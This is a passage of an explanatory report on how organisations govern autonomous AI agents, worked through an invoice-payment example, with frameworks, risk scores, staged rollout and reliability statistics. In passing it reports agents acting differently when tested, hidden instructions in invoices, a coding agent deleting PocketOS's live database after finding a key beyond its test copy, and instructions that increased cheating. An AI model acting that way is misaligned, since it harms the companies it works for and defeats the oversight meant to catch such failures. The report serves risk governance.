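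The classification is less clear when nobody makes such a request. Suppose the manager tells the agent to clear a backlog of queries, and the agent notices which clerks answer fastest and starts sending them more work. Allocating tasks based on workers' individual behaviour is a listed purpose, but neither the developer nor the company intended it. Classifying systems by intended purpose works much better for a tool with a fixed function than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

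### Banks and their supervisors

Banks have long had rules for the models they use to price loans or detect fraud. They test these models, document them and monitor them for errors, a practice called model risk management. In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on this practice, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Hsu formerly headed one of those agencies as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

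There is a case for the exclusion, because model risk management works best for a stable model with known inputs and outputs, while an agent's risks change whenever it gets a new tool, new credential or updated model. But banks already use agents and face these risks despite the exclusion. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has made it harder for supervisors to discuss agents with banks in common terms and to compare agents across banks.

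By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of AI. Financial institutions would apply them in proportion to their size and risks. A bank that operates in both countries would therefore have agents that fall under Singapore's AI guidance but not under the other country's model guidance.

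The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument and issuer | Status | Addressed to | Position on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Voluntary | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No levels or limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO and IEC) | Voluntary, with optional certification | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No levels or limits |
| Framework for Agentic AI (IMDA) | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | From approval of every action to audits afterwards |
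| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | Voluntary | Governments, critical infrastructure, industry | Low-risk tasks only, with autonomy increasing in phases |
| Ten principles (International Scientific Exchange) | Voluntary | Developers, deployers, cloud platforms | Agents earn autonomy by proving reliable |
| Addendum on agents (Australian Government) | "Must" and "should" criteria | Australian government agencies | A human stays in or on the loop |
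| *Key Practices* (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Voluntary | Organisations that train or test capable agents, and possibly deployers | Containment and monitoring for agents with little supervision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight has to suit the level of autonomy |
| SR 26-2 (US banking agencies) | Supervisory guidance | US banks | Excludes agents |
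| Proposed AI guidelines (Monetary Authority of Singapore) | Proposal of November 2025 | Financial institutions in Singapore | Includes agents |

### Low-risk tasks only, or autonomy that agents earn?

These documents differ most on what agents should do today. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA is more permissive. One of its examples is an agent that needs approval for payments above a set amount, which implies that it can make smaller payments without approval. The Exchange participants would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

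Under the Five Eyes advice, the invoice company's agent could match invoices and prepare payments, but a person would presumably still approve each payment, because a task that involves access to a bank account is sensitive. That checking would take 500 hours a month. Under IMDA's model, the agent could pay the routine invoices and refer only the exceptions to the supervisor, which would reduce the checking to about ten hours.

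The two sides are closer in principle than this suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and independence when evaluations justify it and less after failures. They advise on how people should approve high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect agents to be involved in some of them. They most likely mean that agents should start with low-risk tasks and stay there until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The agencies do not say how to tell when these are mature enough, and the Exchange participants are equally vague about how reliable an agent must be to be given a particular level of autonomy.

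The Five Eyes agencies and the Exchange participants disagree on how far an agent's record can be trusted. The agencies warn that tests of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when being tested. They conclude that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible with many current methods. The Exchange participants agree that tests before deployment predict behaviour poorly, so they propose to keep monitoring the agent while it works and to keep the means to stop it.

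Each side seems right about a different kind of risk. If an agent has matched 50,000 ordinary invoices with very few mistakes, its record suggests it will handle the next ordinary invoice well, but is poor evidence of how it will handle one written to deceive it, because attackers look for cases the record does not contain. A company could therefore give a good record much more weight for payments to known suppliers at known accounts than for changes to bank details, where a fraudster has the most to gain.

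The number of documents on each side is not a good guide. IMDA staff sat on the Exchange's steering committee and in its secretariat, so agreement between IMDA and the Exchange is not independent confirmation. The Five Eyes agencies exist to prevent attacks and do not pay for 500 hours of checking.

### From written policy to enforceable rules

Koch argues that ISO and NIST standards state what an organisation should achieve but contain no rules that a running system can execute. An organisation can therefore comply with a standard while its agent has no meaningful controls. For example, a policy that forbids payments to unapproved suppliers prevents them only if software checks the supplier before each payment.

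Koch proposes rewriting each requirement as a rule with seven parts. For the invoice agent, the rule on approved suppliers might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The invoice agent |
| Action | Submit a payment |
| What the rule protects | The company's bank account |
| Condition | The supplier and its account number are both on the approved list |
| Decision | Allow the payment if the condition holds; otherwise refer it to the supervisor |
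| Evidence | A signed log entry with the lookup, the decision and the payment |
| Owner | The payments manager |

Writing a rule out this way reveals gaps in the policy. For instance, the original sentence did not mention account numbers, so an agent could have obeyed it and still sent an approved supplier's payment to a thief's account.

Some requirements do not fit this form. In Koch's scheme, automatic enforcement suits a rule if the software can see the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise and needs little human judgement, and a mistake would be hard to undo. It also helps if the check leaves clear evidence. For Koch's imaginary purchasing agent, a rule requiring human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros is well suited to automatic enforcement. (The amount is Koch's illustration; neither ISO nor NIST sets one.) A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly is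 poorly suited, because no simple check can settle what is fair. The company has to address fairness through the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of unusual cases.

Even a precise rule can fail to achieve its purpose. If the limit is 5,000 euros per payment, an agent can settle a 9,000-euro invoice in two payments of 4,500 without asking anyone. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since a supplier might have asked for instalments. To prevent it, the software would have to add up payments by invoice and by supplier over time. Koch recommends checking whether a rule still captures its original aim and whether it covers sequences of actions as well as single ones.

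An agent with fewer powers also needs less policing. A check on approved suppliers is easier to enforce when the agent can only reach the purchasing system than when it can operate a whole computer. Koch's method is sensible, but it rests on public descriptions of the ISO standards and one worked example, and nobody has yet shown that companies that use it have fewer failures.

A company also needs to tell others what its agent may do, but according to Hsu and colleagues, no published standard specifies how to state this in a form that outsiders can test. Their draft proposes a profile for each deployed agent that describes how autonomous it is, where it operates, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The invoice agent's profile might state that it pays without prior approval, handles only matched invoices from approved suppliers, cannot change bank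 details, and works under a limit that software enforces.

Every element of such a profile can be false. The statement about bank details is false if the agent's permissions let it change them, even if it has never done so. A claim that a person approves each payment is false if the logs show that she accepts everything by reflex. Three of the six authors work at MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The format has not yet been shown to work in practice.

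If the developer updates the model or the company adds a tool, the company also has to retest the affected claims in the profile, and a large enough change voids the whole profile. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would normally remain valid after the same change, because it covers the company's management system and not the agent.

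## How should an organisation decide how much autonomy to grant?

Organisations usually rate the risk of a proposed use before deployment and grant less autonomy where the risk is higher. This is sensible, but two careful people can rate the same use differently, and nobody has yet shown that the ratings predict which agents will cause harm.

### What makes a use risky

IMDA lists ten factors. The first five in the table affect how bad a failure would be, and the other five affect how likely it is.

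| Factor | The risk is higher if | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Errors are costly, or critical processes depend on the agent | Payments leave little room for error |
| Sensitive data | The agent can read confidential data, especially if it remembers them | It reads prices and bank details |
| Access to outside systems | It can leak data to them or disrupt them | It emails suppliers |
| Scope of actions | It can change data as well as read them, or has many tools | It writes to the accounts and pays |
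| Reversibility | People cannot easily undo its actions | The company may not get its money back |
| Autonomy | It chooses its own steps | It uses judgement on unclear invoices |
| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs difficult analysis | It needs about 20 steps per invoice |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Outsiders control what it reads | Every invoice comes from outside |
| Outside supplier | The company can see and control less of it | The company may have bought the agent |
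| System complexity | Several agents interact, or outputs feed back into the system | It works alone for now |

Outside systems add risk in two ways, because data can leak out through them and attacks can come in. To address attacks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through the system. The invoice company's map would start with the text of an invoice and might show that this text can influence the file of suppliers' bank details.

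Because autonomy is only one of the ten factors, a company can often lower the risk without reducing the agent's autonomy, for example by removing the invoice agent's ability to change bank details. IMDA does not weight the factors, so the company has to decide how much each one matters.

The same action can also be safe in one case and dangerous in another. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier can deduct the excess from the next bill, but if it pays a thief, the money is probably gone. This is a reason to rate the agent's actions separately instead of rating the agent as a whole.

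### Tiers for each type of action

Dayos, a company in Singapore that automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers when it gave them to an agent. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos based the tier for each type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
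|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a fix, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to accounting categories, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
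| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. Dayos plans to reconsider some tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. The switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case shows that a company can run such a system, but IMDA gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos assigned actions to the right tiers.

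Some of the boundaries between tiers look doubtful. In tier 1, the person who requested a fix also confirms it, so an impostor who asks for an employee's password to be reset can confirm the fix. IT staff can reset the password again, but they cannot undo the exposure of anything the impostor has already read. Tier 1 includes access requests and tier 3 includes permission changes, although granting access often means changing a permission. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity itself, so it could treat a dangerous request as routine.

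The invoice company could still use the method. It might put payments to known suppliers at known accounts in tier 1, partial deliveries in tier 2 and new bank details in tier 3.

### An agent that prepares but does not decide

The Singaporean bank OCBC chose a stricter arrangement for its private bank, Bank of Singapore, which has to establish where its clients' wealth comes from. An agent system reads tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo. According to IMDA, the system may extract, draft and check but may not make decisions, and it starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People validate and approve the result.

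Bank of Singapore (2025) says that writing such a report now takes one hour instead of ten days. That figure excludes the time people spend reviewing the draft, but writing was evidently slow enough that the bank could keep every decision with its staff and still save time. The invoice company cannot copy this so easily, because its 500 hours a month consist of checking. If people keep checking every invoice, most of the saving disappears.

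Even a restricted system can be hard to classify. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* describes an agent that "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", whereas IMDA's case study rules out self-initiation. Both descriptions could be accurate if a workflow starts the agent and the agent then starts its own subtasks. But readers of one description would probably score the agent's autonomy differently from readers of the other.

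### Scoring by the worst feature

Scoring methods try to make such judgements more consistent. In the TrustX Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC), published in July 2026, Liu and colleagues have the user score an agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. Suppose the invoice agent works at level 4, where it pays matched invoices and refers the exceptions. Its payments go to the bank through the company's accounting system, and it starts with a fresh memory for each batch. The scores might look like this:

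| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | The supervisor can intervene |
| Decision scope | 2 | It decides for one business function |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | Each step builds on earlier ones |
| Action authority | 3 | It executes payments |
| System reach | 2 | It works in several internal systems |
| Blast radius | 2 | Errors mostly affect one department |
| Persistence | 2 | Its memory lasts for one batch |
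| Reversibility | 2 | Suppliers can return overpayments |
| Control authority | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | It reads confidential data |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It does not combine data across batches |
| Data egress paths | 2 | Data leave by a few controlled routes |

The scores add up to 23, an average of 1.92, but the average has no effect on the result. An agent is high-risk if any score is 3 or if it works at level 5, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and low-risk only if every score is 1. ARC also rates an agent medium-risk if its average is 1.5 or more, but any agent with that average has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already makes it medium-risk or high-risk.

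The invoice agent is therefore high-risk because of its single 3, for action authority. That score follows the rubric's wording, which reserves a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". However, Liu and colleagues give a typical transaction agent only a 1 for action authority in their worked examples, although they describe such agents as executing purchases and payments. If the company followed the example instead, its agent would become medium-risk, and the recommended controls would drop from outside validation, regulatory reporting and possibly the board's approval to measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring.

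A stricter scorer might also give reversibility a 3, because a thief will not return the money. The agent would then stay high-risk regardless of its action authority. A change in one score is more likely to alter ARC's result when an agent has only one serious risk than when it has several.

Liu and colleagues defend the method by arguing that low-risk features should never offset a high-risk one. This is a good principle for payments, but it makes agents hard to tell apart. None of the seven kinds of agent in their examples is low-risk. The agent that Feng and colleagues imagined, which runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator, would be in the same tier as one that controls a factory robot.

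### Scoring by formula

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions, also published in July:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

R is the agent's inherent risk score. I measures, from 1 to 10, the greatest financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. A measures the degree of autonomy from 1 to 5, where 1 means a person approves every action and 5 means nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible changes.

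The highest possible R is 38. A score of at least 28.5 puts the agent in Tier 1, a score from 15.2 up to 28.5 in Tier 2, and anything lower in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the highest risk here but the lowest in ARC and at Dayos, which could cause trouble in a company that uses more than one method.

At level 4, the invoice agent refers exceptions but makes routine payments without review, so A is 4. Suppose it has three internal lookup tools, an exchange-rate service, a tool for draft entries, and two tools that count as irreversible, one for sending emails and one for submitting payments. T is then 1.5 + 1 + 2.5 + 10 = 15. If the company sets I at 8, R is 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 15 = 25.2, which puts the agent in Tier 2.

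The 8 is open to dispute. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a 5 to an agent whose recommendations inform an important human decision, and a 10 to one that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. A cautious risk officer could argue that paying invoices without confirmation is just as serious, which would raise I to 10 and R to 30 and move the agent to Tier 1. The payments manager could reply that the average invoice is 2,000 euros and that large ones still need approval. The tier matters because Narayanan and Nagaraj specifically require tests with malicious instructions for Tier 1, though an agent that reads strangers' invoices should face such tests in any tier.

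In their scheme, the head of the business line sets the score, I, and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The second signature is important because the business line saves money if the score is low.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it always puts an agent in the lowest-risk tier if a person approves every action, because A is then 1 and R cannot exceed 14. An agent that prepares million-euro transfers would therefore need only basic checks on its output, on the assumption that the approver reads each transfer before approving it.

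Adding tools can move an agent that is close to a boundary into a higher tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj also say they prove that a large number of tools can never do this by itself. For example, an agent with I at 10, A at 4 and T at 10 has an R of 28 and is in Tier 2. Ten more read-only internal tools raise R to 30 and move the agent to Tier 1. Narayanan and Nagaraj's cap does stop a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score, and an agent with 60 read-only tools in their example scores only 9.2.

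### Do the scores predict incidents?

Nobody has shown that either method predicts incidents. ARC's examples are hypothetical agents with illustrative scores. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents, made one of them fail and confirmed that their system blocked the six agents that depended on it. The simulation tested how the system contains a failure, but not whether agents with high scores fail more often or do more damage. To find that out, someone would have to score many real agents before deployment and later count the incidents in each tier.

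Until then, the weights and cut-offs are only design choices. A company can still learn from the scores if two people assign them separately. If the payments manager gives an 8 and the risk officer a 10, their reasons are more useful than the average of the two scores. The company can apply the stricter tier until they agree.

### When an agent outgrows its category

A score also describes the agent only as it was when it was assessed. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed categories fail when a system's role changes in use. It cites credit-scoring tools that began as decision support but came to make the decisions in practice, because reviewers increasingly deferred to them. Similarly, if the supervisor at the invoice company approves every payment list but hasn't changed anything in months, the agent in effect decides what to pay.

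Engin and Hand would continuously track who makes the decisions, how far the process runs without people, and how responsibility is divided. They also describe thresholds at which oversight has to change, such as when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, or when a system moves from advising to deciding.

They would keep categories, which they consider essential for making decisions. Their model resembles body mass index, a continuous measure to which doctors apply cut-offs. They concede that changing rules too often causes confusion, and that no standard way exists to measure an agent's position on their three dimensions.

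Tiers can therefore still work despite the objection if the company revises them often enough. Liu and colleagues already advise users to reassess an agent after a change in its abilities, tools or setting. But this advice doesn't cover a supervisor who gradually stops reading, so the company also needs triggers based on how people use the agent. It could rescore the agent if the supervisor has changed no payments for a month, or if the amount paid without approval doubles. A month without changes may just mean that the agent is doing well, so the trigger should lead to a reassessment, not an automatic demotion.

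### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concludes that people face more risk as they give up more control. It finds no clear benefit in full autonomy and favours semi-autonomous systems.

They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions an agent has and can, for example, block all contact with outsiders. An agent that creates new functions can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee.

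This definition is narrower than acting without prior approval. An invoice agent that pays everything by itself, but only with the tools the company gave it, would fall one level short of full autonomy on their scale. Letting it also write and run scripts in the accounting system would bring it much closer to what they oppose, even if the supervisor's role did not change. The agent has little need for that ability, so the company loses almost nothing by withholding it.

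Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a strong argument for human control where a mistake could be catastrophic, but a much weaker one where the worst outcome is a limited financial loss. It also shows that people need a separate source of information to check an agent's work, since a supervisor who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has nothing to compare it with.

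*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that the dangers are real but defends agents that act within a delegated scope and with authenticated credentials. This is a good reply for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but it is less convincing for one that writes its own code, because the dispute is about whether such an agent will stay within its scope.

Other critics disagree about how long the objection to full autonomy will hold. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) calls full autonomy premature "at this stage of development". Agents have improved a great deal since then, so any part of its case based on their unreliability needs fresh evidence. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject a time limit on the objection because some of their arguments, such as the threat to jobs, do not depend on how well AI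 works. They respond to the claim that people slow progress down by arguing that removing people leaves them without a meaningful role.

Adewumi and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. They leave each field to decide what form oversight should take. They would probably accept an invoice agent with a fixed goal, regular audits and a supervisor who can halt it.

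### Who accepts the risk that is left

Some risk remains at every tier, and IMDA advises organisations to decide explicitly whether they can tolerate it. IMDA assigns the decision about permitted uses to leaders such as board members, executives and department heads. The payments manager should not accept the risk alone, because her team saves time while the whole company bears any losses.

Suppose an hour of checking costs 40 euros. Moving from approval of every payment to level 4 saves 490 hours a month, or 19,600 euros. If the remaining small errors cost 4,000 euros a month, the company saves 15,600 euros a month overall. But if the supervisor would also have stopped a fraud of one million euros once in fifty months, removing the approval step costs another 20,000 euros a month on average, leaving the company 4,400 euros a month worse off. The finance director could reasonably accept the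 small errors, but the board may need to decide whether to accept a possible loss of a million euros. Whoever accepts the risk should write down the largest loss they have in mind and the date their acceptance expires.

Singapore will soon expect this kind of accountability from financial institutions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its final AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Under the guidelines, institutions should assign clear accountability for AI risks, including those from outside suppliers. Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026* explains that the draft already made boards and senior management responsible for AI oversight, and proposed to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on AI without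 human involvement. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the authority plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

Sometimes the company can avoid much of the risk by not using an agent. IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, in which a program follows fixed rules, suit some tasks better. If a supplier sends its invoices as structured data, a simple program can compare the order number, quantity, price and bank account with the company's records and pay when they all match. Hidden instructions in the invoice would not affect this program, because it only compares values. A mistake in its rules would repeat on every invoice, but an auditor can read the rules and find it.

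If 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices arrive in this form, the company could leave those to the program and give the agent the other 3,000, such as blurred scans, unclear freight charges and partial deliveries. The agent would probably make more errors per invoice, since it would get only the difficult ones, but it would handle far fewer payments. If nearly all suppliers switched to structured invoices, a clerk might process the few left over in less time than it would take to supervise an agent.

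## What evidence should an agent need before it gets more autonomy?

Companies can use risk tiers to decide how much autonomy they might allow an agent, but a new agent has no record to justify that level. The usual approach is to let the agent build a record in stages, starting where its mistakes do no harm. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate both recommend this, but they leave each organisation to choose the stages and the results an agent needs to move up.

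### Five stages, and the way back

For the invoice company, the path might look like this:

| Stage | What the company measures | Who approves the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed test, with invented invoices and a fake bank | Tasks completed, rules broken, wrong tool calls, response to forged invoices | Payments manager and head of IT security | The agent stays here until it passes |
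| 2. Shadow running, on real invoices but without effect | Every disagreement with the clerks, and who was right | Payments manager and risk officer | A broken rule, or a kind of error the closed test missed |
| 3. Approval of every payment | Payments the supervisor corrects or rejects | Risk officer and finance director | More corrections than the agreed limit |
| 4. Approval of exceptions | Errors in a random sample of the other payments, and exceptions the agent failed to refer | Finance director and board | Any payment to an unapproved account, or too many errors in the sample |
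| 5. Audit afterwards | The same errors, total losses, and whether a practice halt works | The board renews its approval every year | The same triggers, or a major change such as a new model |

In stage 2, shadow running, the clerks reach their own answers before anyone sees the agent's, so the comparison is fair. But the clerks still do all the work, and because the agent's emails aren't sent, nobody learns how it would handle a supplier's reply. In stage 3, the agent's emails and payments are real, but the supervisor sees its answer before forming their own and may simply agree with it.

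Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent working without approval may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person to step in, provided that software blocks forbidden actions and the agent has a tested way to fail safely. By that reasoning, stage 4 could be the riskiest, because the company still relies on a supervisor who sees few cases and has lost practice. Before each move to more autonomy, the company should be able to name the control that will catch the problems the approver used to catch.

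It has to be easier to move an agent back a stage than to move it up. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that it doesn't keep making payments while people debate whether to intervene. The company can also move back one type of payment at a time. If the agent mishandles partial deliveries, invoices for those can return to stage 3 while ordinary invoices stay at stage 4.

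A staged rollout can also limit who uses an agent and what it can connect to. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, gave its own developers sole access to two coding agents, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. According to IMDA's case study, GovTech used that phase to build central logging and a controlled way to connect tools, then began extending access to other agencies.

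IMDA, the Australian Signals Directorate and Hsu and colleagues offer no measurements of whether such caution prevents harm, though it seems obvious that it does. The GovTech case has no incident counts or comparison group. A firm with many offices could test this by staging the rollout in a randomly chosen half of them, but few firms would agree to an unstaged rollout in the other half.

### What the tests have to cover

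IMDA wants tests to cover whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. The invoice agent should pay the right supplier the right amount once. It should refer a payment above its limit, look up the order before it drafts a payment, and check whether a payment went through before trying again.

Testers also need to examine the whole sequence of actions. An agent that reads a payroll file it doesn't need before paying an invoice correctly would still pass a test that checks only the payment. In a trial by Google and Singaporean government bodies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to include everything. Testers could not have worked out which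 instruction to fix from the finished form alone.

Hsu and colleagues would add harder cases to the routine ones: tasks just outside the agent's remit, conflicting instructions, outdated data, hidden instructions in outside documents, and people who respond late to a request for help. To test access limits at the property company City Developments, the consultancy Knovel logged in as users with restricted rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those users were not allowed to see. A tester could do the same with the invoice agent by writing to it as a supplier and asking what a competitor charges.

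The test environment should resemble the real one without being connected to it, so it should not contain working credentials for real systems, such as a bank account. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was working in a test copy, but it found a key that also gave access to the real system.

Grading is another weak point. IMDA suggests fixed checks for tool calls, which a program can mark as correct or incorrect, and AI or human graders for the agent's reasoning. AI graders can be lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance work, so people should regrade a sample.

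### Why a high average is not enough

Two agents with the same success rate can deserve very different treatment. Suppose one agent handles nine of ten equally common kinds of invoice perfectly and always fails on the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of success on every invoice. The company can send the tenth kind to a clerk and let the first agent do the rest, but it can't do this with the second agent because its failures aren't limited to one kind of invoice.

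Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times and score the agent's consistency on that task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first invoice agent would score 1 and the second 0.64.

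Researchers tested 15 models on a set of general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Over two years of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest, and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. A company should therefore use the same method to test its own agent.

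Their results on confidence matter for stage 4, where the agent has to recognise which cases to refer. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Recent models are better calibrated, but on the general assistant tasks they had not noticeably improved at the separate skill of picking out likely failures. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every invoice and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose which invoices to check.

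An average success rate also hides the size of a failure. An agent that pays 9,999 invoices correctly and then sends a million euros to a fraudster has a success rate of 99.99% but has lost 5% of the month's spending. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude safety from their overall reliability score. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the customer-service tasks, which is a concern for payment agents.

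Hsu and colleagues address this with floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that the company sets before testing. Good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. For the invoice agent, "never pays an account that is not on the approved list" should be a floor, while a wrong department code can count towards an error rate.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that has processed 3,000 invoices without a failure could still have a failure rate above zero, because a run of successes may be partly luck.

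If the agent fails on a share p of invoices, and failures are independent, the chance that it handles n invoices in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean invoices, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, or ten failures a month if the company processes 10,000 invoices a month. An agent with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of processing 3,000 invoices without a failure. The table shows how many clean invoices the company would need for stricter limits, and how long a person would take to check them at three minutes each.

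| Failure rate to rule out | Clean invoices needed | Time at full volume | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a month | 3,000 | 9 days | 150 |
| 1 a month | 30,000 | 3 months | 1,500 |
| 1 in 50 months | 1,500,000 | 12.5 years | 75,000 |

The trials in the first two rows are practical for a company that hopes to save 490 hours a month. The last row represents the million-euro fraud happening once in fifty months. No trial will rule that out, so the company has to prevent such a loss or limit its size, for example by capping payments.

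A record with one failure is still useful evidence. With one failure in 3,000 invoices, the bound rises to about 0.16%, or 16 failures a month. Restarting the count after each failure and reporting only the clean run is a mistake, because it gives the agent repeated chances to pass by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

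The bound also depends on the checkers catching every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 apparently clean invoices only rule out a failure rate above 0.2%.

The weakest assumption is that each invoice is an independent trial. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent reads a given supplier's format either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The company then has 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of suppliers the agent misreads is 1%. A second month of invoices from the same suppliers would hardly improve that bound.

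### When the record stops counting

The 3/n bound applies to future invoices only if they resemble the past ones and the same agent processes them. It is weak evidence about invoices from a newly acquired subsidiary abroad, and weaker still about invoices designed to deceive the agent. Evidence that the agent is safe under attack has to come from testers who try to break it, and from limits that hold even if the testers succeed.

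After a model update, the second condition no longer holds. The new version may be better on average and still fail on invoices that the old one handled well, so the company should review the approval again. IMDA recommends a light review for minor changes such as refined instructions, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. A light review may not be enough for changes to instructions, since a single sentence was enough to increase cheating in Vaid's experiments. The company should at least rerun its automated tests after any wording change.

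Reopening the approval doesn't have to mean repeating months of work. The company can keep several thousand past invoices with known correct answers and run the new version on them in shadow mode. If it passes, the agent could return to stage 4 with a larger audit sample for the first few weeks. The company has to know about the update to do this, so its contract should require the developer to give notice and keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

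Hsu and colleagues propose giving each agent a reliability profile that records how good the evidence is and when it expires. At the lowest of its three levels of assurance, the company compiles the profile from documents and settings without running the agent. At the middle level, the company tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the same tests. Autonomy, operating context, permitted actions and controls each get their own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. An invoice agent with independently tested permissions but untested controls would therefore get the lowest overall level.

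A named owner signs the profile, and even if nothing changes it is valid only for a fixed period. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option in which the profile lapses every so many days unless someone renews it. This would suit the invoice company, because people forget to report changes, and an expiry date works even when they do. (AI developers make a related kind of argument for their own models, called a safety case.)

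### What driverless cars add

Driverless cars have a far longer record of staged autonomy than office agents. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). By Waymo's own count, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference of 841 (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

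Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The institute explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the comparison takes laborious adjustment because driverless companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules.

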